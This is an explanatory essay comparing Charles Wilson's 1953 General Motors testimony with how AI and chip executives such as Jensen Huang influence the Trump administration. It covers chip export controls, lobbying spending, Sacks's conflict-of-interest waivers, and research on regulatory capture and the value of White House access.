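# How AI and chip company leaders influence the US President, and the comparison with General Motors

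## What did Charles Wilson say about General Motors?

The heads of the leading American artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and of the firms that design AI chips, meet President Donald Trump, telephone him and travel with him. They often argue that their companies' success is also the nation's, and Trump has made the same argument himself. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia in November 2026, Trump pressed its board to reinstate him, arguing that this would be best for the company and for America, as Madhani and Rugaber reported in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026). The board agreed within two weeks.

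In January 1953, senators asked Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Motors and Dwight Eisenhower's choice for Secretary of Defense, whether he could put the country ahead of the company. People usually misquote his answer as "What's good for General Motors is good for the country." People who apply the comparison to AI claim that government policy now treats a leading company's interest as the same as the nation's. Wilson's actual answer is more useful for this comparison because it contains two claims and a reason for them.

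### The closed hearing

Wilson had been president of General Motors since 1941 and had directed its huge war production. He owned 39,470 of its shares, worth more than $2.5 million according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official biography, *Charles E. Wilson*. The company was also the country's largest defence contractor, so as head of the Pentagon he would be running its biggest customer. Wilson does not seem to have expected trouble over this. He was giving up a salary of about $600,000 for one of about $22,000, and according to American Heritage (1995) he told reporters he expected to be surprised "at how easily those boys can be handled".

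The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Wilson on 15 January 1953 in a hearing closed to the public and the press. Robert Hendrickson, a Republican from New Jersey, noted that Wilson had said more than once that morning that he saw no conflict between his shareholdings and the post. Hendrickson then asked whether Wilson could make a decision that served the United States but was "extremely adverse" to General Motors and to his stock.

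"Yes, sir; I could," Wilson replied, but he added that he could not conceive of such a case. "For years I thought what was good for our country was good for General ..." he explained. "The difference did not exist. Our company is too big." He said the company went with the welfare of the country and that its contribution to the nation was considerable. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the exchange at length from the published transcript.

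Wilson's next remarks are rarely quoted. He recalled that on a train journey near the end of the war, he had seen the total of American lend-lease (war supplies sent to allies) to Russia and thought that the Russians would have needed none of it if they had had a General Motors. He said that if a conflict did arise, he would take it to the President. Hendrickson admitted he could not think of an example either, "but we never know what is in store for us."

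Wilson then thought of a possible conflict. The government might start seizing companies' property, as the Iranians had. He considered this barely possible, but said he would not like it and "I think I would quit". So in the one conflict he could imagine, he would resign before acting against the company's interest. This is hard to reconcile with his "Yes, sir" a minute earlier, although nationalisation is an extreme test and someone could object to it on principle without thinking of his shares.

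### How the answer became a slogan

The transcript did not come out for some days, so reporters relied on people who had been in the room. According to Conversable Economist, those people told them that Wilson had simply said "What's good for General Motors is good for the country." The Library of Congress' *When a quote is not (exactly) a quote* reproduces a *New York Times* report of 23 January that gives a different version, in which the "widely quoted remark" still has both halves but puts the company's good first. The same report added that some of those present did not remember Wilson making the remark.

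It is less clear who distorted the sentence. American Heritage blames liberals who had just lost power after twenty years, and accuses them of twisting the words, leaking them and repeating "the lie endlessly". That is the magazine's opinion, and it doesn't name a leaker. *Time*'s *The Testing of Engine Charlie*, written in 1953 when the record had just appeared, was milder. (The nickname distinguished Wilson from "Electric Charlie", the Charles E. Wilson who had run General Electric.) The article said that leaks had made Wilson look arrogant, and that the record showed he "had not been as bad as his press". It attributed some of the damage to Wilson being a chatty witness who thought that senators wanted a new answer when they repeated a question.

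Democrats used the short version of Wilson's remark in their campaigns, and the comic strip *Li'l Abner* had a character named General Bullmoose who believed that what was good for General Bullmoose was good for the U.S.A. Wilson tried for a few years to explain the context, then reportedly gave up. On leaving office in 1957, he said, "I have never been too embarrassed over the thing ..."

### Why he had to sell the shares

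The committee was more interested in Wilson's General Motors stock than in his philosophy. The law at the time forbade officials to award contracts to companies in which they had an interest, but it did not clearly cover Wilson, because his subordinates would handle the contracts. He said that if a General Motors contract reached him, he would pass it to someone else, "to the White House if necessary". The senators replied that a secretary can influence his subordinates. They had been less strict with Electric Charlie, who kept his General Electric shares while he directed defence mobilisation, on the ground that his office bought nothing.

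Wilson resisted, arguing that ordinary Americans owned more and more of the country's corporations. He also said he did not see what else a man should do with his money: "I do not particularly want to go into the apple business, for instance."

By the night of the inaugural ball, Eisenhower was telling Wilson to do whatever would qualify him for the post. A few hours later George Humphrey, the new Secretary of the Treasury, learned from friends in Congress that the Senate would not confirm Wilson unless he sold his shares. After two days of talks, Wilson agreed to give his family up to 20 per cent of the shares, sell the rest and pay several hundred thousand dollars in capital-gains tax.

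The committee was still not satisfied and held another hearing on 23 January, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination* (1953). Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader, asked why Wilson was keeping his other investments, including shares in a bank and a small oil company. Richard Russell of Georgia raised the 1,737 General Motors shares that Wilson was still due to receive as bonuses over four years. Wilson offered to sell each batch as it arrived. Russell objected that the value of those shares would meanwhile depend partly on the company's profits from government contracts. "If I had come here to cheat, by God, I wouldn't be here," Wilson told him, but he agreed to accept cash from General Motors instead of the shares. The committee then approved him unanimously, and the full Senate approved him by 77 votes to 6.

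The committee then applied the same treatment to others. Its hearings of 28 and 29 January, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nominations* (1953), dealt with the General Motors shares of Roger Kyes, Wilson's deputy, and the holdings of the men chosen to run the Army and the Air Force. Stars and Stripes (1953) reported that Kyes had testified earlier, behind closed doors, that he could make more money as a General Motors vice president than by stealing in the defence job. The senators removed Wilson's personal stake without having to decide whether his theory of company and country was true.

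### Two claims and one reason

Wilson said that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, and "vice versa", meaning that what was good for General Motors was also good for the country. A person can believe either claim without the other. For example, a shipping line may do well whenever the country does, but it may also profit from a war that ruins everyone else.

Hendrickson had asked about a decision that was good for the country but bad for the company. Wilson answered him by saying that what was good for the country was good for General Motors. If that is always true, no such decision can exist. The half of Wilson's sentence that became famous, that what was good for General Motors was good for the country, rules out a different conflict, in which an official enriches the company at the country's expense, for instance by overpaying for tanks.

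Wilson therefore did assert the slogan when he said "vice versa", although his defenders sometimes suggest it was invented. But the slogan leaves out the half of his statement that answered the question, and the "Yes, sir; I could" that came before. It also drops "for years I thought", which a charitable reader could take to mean that he no longer believed it. That reading is hard to defend because he went straight on in the present tense, saying the company "is too big".

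General Motors was so large that it was reasonable to expect its fortunes and the country's to move together over the years. In 1955 its sales were worth 2.3 per cent of the whole economy, so a national slump was bound to hurt it, and its collapse would have hurt the nation. But its size is a much weaker reason to expect any one decision to benefit both. An inflated contract, for example, moves money from taxpayers to shareholders whether the company is large or small. A Secretary of Defense makes decisions one at a time, so Hendrickson's question was fair even if Wilson was right about the long run.

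### The same equation in AI

Nvidia designs the chips that developers use to train and run many of the leading AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In June 2026 Nvidia was worth roughly $5 trillion, more than any other company (Boak, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*, 2026). Since 2022, US export controls have forbidden the sale of advanced AI chips to China without a government licence. Three Nvidia products matter most in the dispute over these sales. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with the controls, the H200 is much more powerful, and Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200.

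In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China and take 25 per cent for the government. The next day the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, held a press briefing, published as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. Chris McGuire, a fellow there, said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China. He said the administration now viewed such exports more as commercial transactions than as national security ones. Its "overriding thesis", he said, was that "what's good for American companies is inherently good for U.S. national security", which had generally not been the view before.

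McGuire was giving his own account of other people's thinking, and he had a stake in the older policy. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* introduces a guest named Chris, evidently McGuire, as a State Department civil servant who worked on technology and national security at the White House under President Biden. His version also differs slightly from Wilson's because it is about companies in general, and about security more than welfare.

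The closest echo of the slogan is in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 commentary by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who summed up Huang's position as "what's good for Nvidia is good for America". This is Mowshowitz's hostile paraphrase, although he discloses that he owns Nvidia shares and would presumably profit from the sales he opposes.

In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang came close to saying this but did not quite say it. He asked Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial", which is Wilson's "vice versa" applied to a whole industry. He also said that AI models that ran best on foreign hardware would be "bad news for us", where "us" could mean Nvidia or the United States. When Patel pressed him on how shipping chips to China would keep America ahead, Huang asked, "Do you consider me part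 of the United States?"

Jensen Huang had equated Nvidia's interests with America's before. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 per cent to nothing, and that policy had "caused America to lose one of the largest markets in the world". His reasoning is that a rule that hurts the company so much cannot be good for the country. This is the negative form of the second half of Wilson's sentence, which implied that what was good for General Motors was good for the country.

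But Huang allows exceptions. Patel asked him to imagine a Chinese company using Nvidia chips to build the first AI model that could find the security holes in American software. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." He also wants the United States always to have the best chips and the most of them. Huang's argument differs from Wilson's because it relies less on his company's size than on programmers' habits. He argues that half the world's AI developers are in China, and that if they build on American technology, their work strengthens America's position.

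Others attribute the equation of company and national interests to Trump, or reject it. Brands (2026), in *Nvidia's power is distorting America's AI strategy*, writes that the President has in effect declared Nvidia and several AI developers to be national champions, whose success or failure will determine America's standing in the world. Brands thinks the country needs these companies but cannot assume they will be loyal to its strategy. An essay in The American Mind describes "an irreconcilable tension between national interest and fiduciary duty", the duty a company's managers owe its shareholders.

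Something like Hendrickson's question has come up again in the Senate. In December 2025 a reporter asked Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, whether Nvidia's interests were fully aligned with national security. Rounds answered that Nvidia understood that it was an American company and that export controls mattered. His Republican colleague John Kennedy skipped a meeting with Huang that day because he did not consider him "an objective, credible source" on sales to China. Brown (2025) reports both senators' comments in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*.

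### Who decides, and what access means

Formally, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules and issues licences, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications. But the President can settle the policy himself. Rush Doshi, another speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, guessed from outside the administration that Trump had probably done so with the H200, "with a few aides telling him it's a good idea", while much of the administration disagreed. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) describes how David Sacks, the President's top AI adviser, publicly called in May 2025 for the end of a broad chip export rule left over from the Biden administration, and the Trump administration scrapped it.

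If so few people decide, it matters a lot who can talk to them. A company has access if it can make its case in person to the President or to the officials who decide for him, and it has influence if its efforts change a decision. Lobbying is any contact with officials meant to affect policy, and US law requires companies to disclose only part of it.

Access is much easier to establish than influence. On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and, by his own account, discussed export controls on Nvidia's chips. The H200 announcement came five days later. The meeting proves that Huang had access, but to prove influence one would have to know what Trump would have done if they had not met. He may have wanted the government's share of the money or calmer relations with Beijing, or he may simply have agreed with Sacks. Writers on the subject often claim influence without addressing other explanations.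 Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference* (2025) stated that Nvidia "has been rewarded" for Huang's relationship with the President. Doshi made a similar claim more carefully, saying "I think" before attributing the H200 decision largely to lobbying "within and outside the administration".

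## How do company leaders reach the President?

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objected to Huang meeting Trump privately in December 2025. She wanted Huang to testify "publicly and under oath" instead of "pushing his agenda in secret meetings" (The National, 2025). The White House publishes no minutes of such meetings, so outsiders usually learn only that one took place and what the participants choose to disclose. It is easier to find out how company leaders get these meetings.

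### Meetings, telephone calls and meals

Chief executives often meet officials after their staff have done much of the work on a policy. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies can voluntarily give the government their models for a security check before release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to a critical profile of its chief executive, Sam Altman, by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. A spokesperson confirmed only after the signing that Altman would be meeting administration officials and members of both parties in Congress.

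Telephone calls leave even less trace, unless the President mentions them. On 23 October 2025 Trump announced that he had called off a planned deployment of federal forces to San Francisco. He named Huang and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, among the people who had telephoned to speak up for the city. San Francisco's mayor had also pressed him. Presidents rarely name company leaders' calls as a reason for changing their minds, though this decision had nothing to do with chips.

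White House meals are more public. On 4 September 2025 Trump gave a dinner for the heads of Meta, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. He went round the table on camera while his guests thanked him and described how much they were investing. A dinner like this gives a chief executive some time near the President and his officials, though it is too crowded to be a good place to argue about an export licence. Trump held a similar lunch in September 2026, connected with an accord on superintelligence.

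### Trips and advisory seats

Trump also takes executives abroad, or meets them there. Huang and Altman were with him at an investment forum in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, during his tour of the Gulf. Huang announced there that Nvidia would sell 18,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, a new Saudi AI company. Trump pointed out in his speech that Huang had come and Tim Cook of Apple had not. Foreign trips are especially useful to chip companies because they bring together the customer, the seller and the government that must approve the export.

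A seat on an advisory council is a more formal route. In March 2026 Trump appointed Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council can recommend policies, but it can't issue a licence or write a rule. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from Issue One, which campaigns against the power of money in politics, therefore overstates the effect of the appointments when it says they give these men "direct influence over federal policy". Members do get a standing reason to talk to the White House about technology, which their competitors outside the council lack.

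### Officials in between

Most of a company's contact is with the people around the President. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 2026) reported, citing sources, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's department licenses chip exports and he sits in the cabinet, so he could act on Nvidia's case himself and take it to Trump. The day after the CBS story, Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported that senators were going to question Lutnick about the sales.

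Susie Wiles, Trump's former chief of staff, was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. She coordinated the many departments and agencies involved in AI policy. The article says "staff upheavals" followed. A company that spends months winning over an official may have to start again when that official leaves, which gives its chief executive a good reason to want to be able to call the President directly.

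Some of the officials used to work in the industry. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan, who became a senior White House adviser on AI policy in early 2025, had been a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm. Such officials already know the executives and tend to share their view of the technology. A company may therefore get a sympathetic hearing without asking for anything, which makes its influence hard to detect.

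People also move from government to the companies. Nvidia (2026) named five lobbyists in its disclosure report for the first quarter of 2026. One had worked in the White House during Trump's first term, another had worked in his Treasury, and a third had been an assistant secretary of homeland security under Biden. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, employs a lobbyist who was Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

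### David Sacks

David Sacks, who founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017, is the most controversial of the officials from the industry. Trump made him the White House's "AI and crypto czar" at the start of his second term, and Sacks stayed at his firm. He could do both jobs because he was a special government employee. These part-time federal officials may work for the government for up to 130 days a year and may keep outside business interests under looser ethics rules than full-time staff.

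Even so, a criminal law on conflicts of interest applied to Sacks. It bars an official from taking part in a government matter that affects his own finances unless he first gets a waiver. To grant one, the White House must find that his interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. Sacks received two waivers in 2025, one for digital assets and one for AI. He and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, and he also gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI.

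Critics think Sacks kept too many of his investments. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* counts more than 400 AI-related technology companies in which Sacks and Craft still have investments. It argues that these companies benefit from the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which gave Sacks a part in organising lawsuits against the states. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering AI policy "to the benefit of industry". An investigation published by *The New York Times* in November 2025 gave a similar count and noted that his disclosures did not give the value of the remaining stakes.

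Sacks dismissed the newspaper's article as a string of anecdotes that did not support its headline. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. She said he had followed the rules for special government employees, and that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell and which he could keep. She also said public service had cost him money.

The critics' count is a weak measure because it can include both companies that build AI models and software companies that have added a chatbot to their product, and because 400 tiny stakes may matter less than one large one. But Sacks's reply does not fully answer the criticism either. He could have followed every rule and still had a conflict, since a waiver allows an official to work on a matter despite having an interest in it. Senators also could not make him sell his holdings, as they had made Wilson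 do, because his post did not require their confirmation.

In March 2026 Sacks said that he had used up his 130 days and would carry on as co-chair, with Kratsios, of the science and technology council on which Huang and Zuckerberg sit. The council is advisory, whereas his job as "czar" had put him inside the White House. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, still called him "Trump AI advisor" in November. Hashim also found, from a Utah company filing, that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that wants less regulation of AI, are senior executives at Craft. The filing connects the group to Sacks's firm but does not show that Sacks directs the group.

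The White House plans to scale back its use of special government employees, according to a November *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Trims Special Status for Private Sector Aides* (2026).

### Gifts, pledges and praise

Companies can give unlimited amounts to the committee that funds a president's inauguration, and the committee must disclose its larger donors. Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Google each gave $1 million for Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, and Altman personally gave the same amount. The committee raised about $239 million. Because so many companies gave the same amount, the donations cannot explain why one of them later had better access than another. A donation may have been expected in return for access, so its effect would be noticeable mainly for a company that did not give.

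Donations to the new White House ballroom are less transparent. In October 2025 the White House released a list of donors that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but did not say how much each had given. Google's contribution is known because its subsidiary YouTube had settled a lawsuit that Trump brought over the suspension of his account, and $22 million of the settlement went towards the ballroom. Nvidia was not on the list, but Huang soon said publicly that he was proud to have contributed.

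Pledges to invest in the United States involve much larger sums, at least on paper. On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman, Ellison and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. On 14 April Nvidia said that it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the country within four years. At the September dinner Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would spend at least $600 billion by 2028. He later apologised to Trump, in a remark picked up by a microphone, and said he had not been sure which number Trump wanted to go with.

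Zuckerberg's aside suggests that a company has some freedom in choosing its figure. It can include spending it had already planned, or its partners' spending, and nobody can check a four-year total until the four years are over. But the President can immediately present the announcement as a result of his policies. A pledge doesn't guarantee a favour in return. On 15 April 2025, the day after announcing its pledge, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to sell the H20 chip to China.

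Company leaders also praise the President publicly, which costs them no money. At an AI summit in Washington in July 2025, Huang said that "America's unique advantage that no country could possibly have is President Trump." Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) treats such remarks as part of a method the technology industry has learned: spend record amounts, visit the White House, and "flatter the president as often as you can". Some executives may mean what they say. Whether or not Trump is listening, Huang makes the same argument, that exports strengthen America.

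### What the companies spend on lobbyists

Besides these personal routes, companies use the older method of hiring lobbyists. Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24 | 26.29 | nearly 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 15 | 16.62 | 5.3 |
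| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's annual totals are the sums of the amounts in the quarterly filings that Legilist reproduces. OpenAI's 2024 total is the sum of the amounts in the quarterly filings listed by Ithildin, a small research site. The other figures come from Issue One's two analyses of the filings. The 2024 amounts for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage changes Issue One gives.

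Nvidia's lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold in one year. The company continued at roughly the same rate in the first quarter of 2026, when it reported $1.29 million. Anthropic's spending grew faster. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported record spending by both Anthropic and OpenAI between January and March. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

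Filings for July to September 2026 show no drop in lobbying spending. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a combined total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter. This figure isn't comparable with the others in the table. It implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own totals in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO probably adds the fees that outside lobbying firms report, which companies must already include in their own totals, so some of the money may be counted twice.

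Many other interests now lobby on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

Companies that spend more on lobbying do not always get more personal access to the President. In 2025 Nvidia spent less than a fifth as much as Meta, yet Huang met Trump days before the H200 decision. Meta spent more partly because it has more to lobby about, including children's safety online, while Nvidia cared most about exports. A company may also spend more because its relations with the government are bad. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists topics including military procurement and "Supply Chain Risk", the label that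 the Pentagon had applied to Anthropic during a dispute earlier in the year.

### The $10.5 million campaign

CBS News gave a larger figure, reporting that Teter helped run a lobbying campaign worth nearly $10.5 million to persuade federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China. Teter was a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, and helped direct its lobbying. If this is right, Nvidia could make its case in the name of a whole industry, which sounds better to a senator than a request from the company that would gain most.

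It is less clear whose money this was. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) compared the CBS total with the disclosure reports. Nvidia's own lobbying in 2025 accounted for $4.97 million (Issue One's total is slightly lower), and Pritchard could not trace another $3.7 million to any filing. Pritchard writes for a small technology site, so this is a weak check on a large news organisation, and CBS may have had documents or sources beyond the public record. Even so, the $10.5 million cannot safely be treated as the association's own spending or added to Nvidia's total in the table.

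### What the spending figures leave out

Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists neither Huang nor Teter as a lobbyist. The law counts employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying, and a chief executive can easily stay below that. On trade, Nvidia's five listed lobbyists reported contacting both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and three policy offices that serve the President, but not the White House Office, where his closest aides work. Anthropic's lobbyists did report contacting that office for the second quarter. Someone relying only on these forms might conclude that Anthropic was closer to Trump than Nvidia was.

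The totals are not quite comparable either, because companies may choose between three accounting methods. Anthropic used the lobbying law's definitions for its first-quarter report, while Nvidia used the tax code's, which can include lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public.

Lobbying totals exclude inauguration gifts, money for the ballroom, investment pledges and money for election campaigns. They also exclude the cost of a chief executive's time and of travel to meet the President. Trade associations report their lobbying as a single sum, so the public cannot see which member's dues paid for what. Some of Nvidia's shareholders have sought more detail through a resolution, published by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), that asks the company for a yearly report of its payments for direct and indirect lobbying, with the amount and recipient of each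 indirect payment.

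## Does access change government decisions?

A yearly report like the one Nvidia's shareholders want would show what the company pays for lobbying, but not whether the lobbying changed any official's decision. Economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations of how companies influence officials, and the right remedy depends on which is true. For example, a ban on gifts would stop an official from trading a licence for a donation, but would not affect an official who simply believes what the company tells him.

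### How a company can influence an official

The economist George Stigler described influence as an exchange of favours in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Companies want things that only the state can give, such as subsidies or protection from competitors, and politicians want to stay in office. As ProMarket (2021) explains the theory, an industry can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office. The public usually loses, but each person loses too little to organise against it, while a few large producers can organise easily. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that it works mainly for their benefit.

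This is the classic account of regulatory capture, in which public policy serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. A mostly admiring essay in ProMarket criticizes him for overclaiming. He did acknowledge that the state may also impose regulation on an industry that does not want it, and the export controls on AI chips are clearly an example.

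A company can also influence an official by giving him information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they do not understand AI turn to experts, most of whom work for the dominant technology companies and have a stake in the outcome. Such advice can still be useful.

Suppose an official thinks that a proposed chip sale has a 40 per cent chance of serving the nation, and that the company knows whether it does. The company always speaks up for a sale that serves the nation. It also speaks up for half of the sales that do not. Out of 100 such proposals, the official can expect the following:

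| | Serves the nation | Does not | Chance that the sale serves the nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company speaks up | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Company stays silent | 0 | 30 | 0% |

When the company speaks up, the official should raise his estimate of the chance that the sale serves the nation from 40 per cent to 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent. If he approves every sale with a better than even chance, he will approve 40 good sales and 30 bad ones, whereas he would have approved none without the company's advice.

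If the company supports every sale, however, it backs the 60 bad proposals as well as the 40 good ones, so the official's estimate should stay at 40 per cent. The company may be right about a particular sale, but the official would have heard the same argument if it were wrong. Nvidia's case for selling chips to China, for instance, is evidence that the sale is good only if Nvidia would have kept quiet about a harmful one. An official who forgets this can be persuaded by a company's support even when it gives him no information about whether the sale is good.

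Lobbyists also do a lot of work for officials who already agree with them, and Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that this is their main activity. In their model, a lobbyist picks legislators who share his client's aim and gives them policy information, political intelligence and labour so that they can get more done, rather than buying their votes or changing their minds. The journalist Matt Yglesias, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), describes how this affects legislators' priorities. They come to Washington with several causes, find that help is available only for those that moneyed interests support, and spend more of their time on those, so their priorities can shift without bribery.

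Hall and Deardorff were writing about Congress, but their model could apply to the White House too. The companies could change a decision without changing anyone's opinion, by giving figures and draft arguments to an adviser who already favours chip exports. A colleague who opposes exports would have to find his own.

The legal scholar James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) that, in the years before the 2008 crash, banks convinced regulators that deregulation was in the public interest. According to ProMarket's summary, he proposed that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they think have higher status, and people they know socially. A White House dinner for chief executives could influence officials in all three ways, even if nobody mentions a policy.

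Kwak's theory of cultural capture is hard to test. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and that data on regulators' social lives is scarce. In a blog post introducing the chapter, he wrote that he had found it difficult even to distinguish cultural capture from ordinary ideology. The same difficulty arises with the Trump officials who came from venture capital. They may have learned to oppose regulation from their colleagues, or joined the industry because they already held that view.

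Companies can influence a government without contacting it, because the economy depends on them. This is called structural power. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described it in *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he argued that governments in market economies depend on companies for investment and jobs but cannot order companies to provide them. Officials therefore have to make investment attractive, and they try to anticipate what business needs. Wilson came close to describing this power from the company's side when he said "Our company is too big." If spending on AI supports the stock market, a president has a reason to look after Nvidia whether or not Huang calls him.

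Structural power makes access harder to study, because the largest companies tend to have the most of both. A researcher who compares companies that get meetings with companies that don't may credit the meetings with outcomes that were due to company size.

### What share prices can measure

Governments rarely record why they made a decision, so many researchers study share prices instead. If investors expect a political connection to bring a company contracts or lighter regulation, its shares should rise when they learn of the connection. Share prices also move with the whole market, so researchers subtract that movement and call the remainder the abnormal return.

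*How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) calculates cumulative abnormal returns for 47 newspaper announcements that Japanese companies had hired retired senior officials. An abnormal return is the part of a share-price change that the market's movement does not explain. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent that the market moves. On the day it announces that it has hired a former minister, the market rises 1 per cent and the shares rise 2.3 per cent. The expected rise was 1.5 per cent, so the abnormal return is 0.8 per cent. The next day the market falls 0.4 per cent, and the shares fall 0.5 per cent instead of the expected 0.6 per cent. That day's abnormal return is 0.1 per cent, which brings the cumulative abnormal return over the two days to 0.9 per cent.

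The method works only with many events, because a company's shares can move by several per cent on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to politics. These movements mostly cancel out when averaged over thousands of cases. Even then, an abnormal return measures what investors believe, so if they all wrongly think a White House visit is valuable, the shares of visiting companies will still go up.

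### Meetings at the White House

*All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on presidential access. (Jiekun Huang is a finance professor at the University of Illinois and should not be confused with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.) Brown and Huang searched the Obama White House's published visitor logs for top executives of 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies, and found 2,401 meetings with federal officials between 2009 and 2015. In a given year, about 11 per cent of the companies had an executive who visited. These were mostly large companies, and they made up about 40 per cent of the sample's stock market value. Companies were more likely to gain access if they had given more to Obama's campaigns, spent more on lobbying or held more government contracts.

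From one day before a meeting to ten days after it, the visiting company's shares had an average abnormal return of 0.38 per cent, or $38 million for a company worth $10 billion. The average was 0.51 per cent for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent, and 0.27 per cent for the rest. For a company of Nvidia's size, 0.38 per cent would be about $19 billion. This method cannot show what a single meeting was worth, because so small a percentage cannot be distinguished from the normal daily movements of a company's shares.

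Brown and Huang offer several pieces of evidence against the possibility that executives simply visit the White House when their companies are doing well anyway. Shares rose again when the White House released the logs, especially if the press had not reported the visit. An earlier version of the study, summarised by the Cato Institute, also looked at cancelled visits and found no significant effect. This comparison is useful but not perfect, since a company may cancel because the matter it wanted to discuss has gone away. The earlier version also found that most of the gain came from meetings with the President and his top aides.

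Brown and Huang also studied Trump's victory in 2016, which suddenly made connections to the Obama administration worthless. In the three days after the election, shares in companies that had enjoyed access did about 0.7 per cent worse than shares in similar companies that had not, after allowing for differences in donations, lobbying and government contracts. But Obama's policies may have suited some of these companies, which would then have lost from the election even if their executives had never visited the White House.

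Brown and Huang compared companies that had meetings with similar companies that had none, before and after the meetings. The companies that had meetings later won more government contracts and got more favourable treatment from regulators. This is better evidence about government decisions than share prices are. But a company is likely to ask for a meeting when it expects a contract or a ruling, so the meeting may not have caused the outcome, and matching it with a company of similar size does not fully solve that problem. Contracts also explain only a small part of the gain to shareholders. The earlier version of the paper put the extra profit from contracts at about 0.09 per cent of a company's value, compared with an abnormal return of 0.865 per cent over a longer period of 51 trading days.

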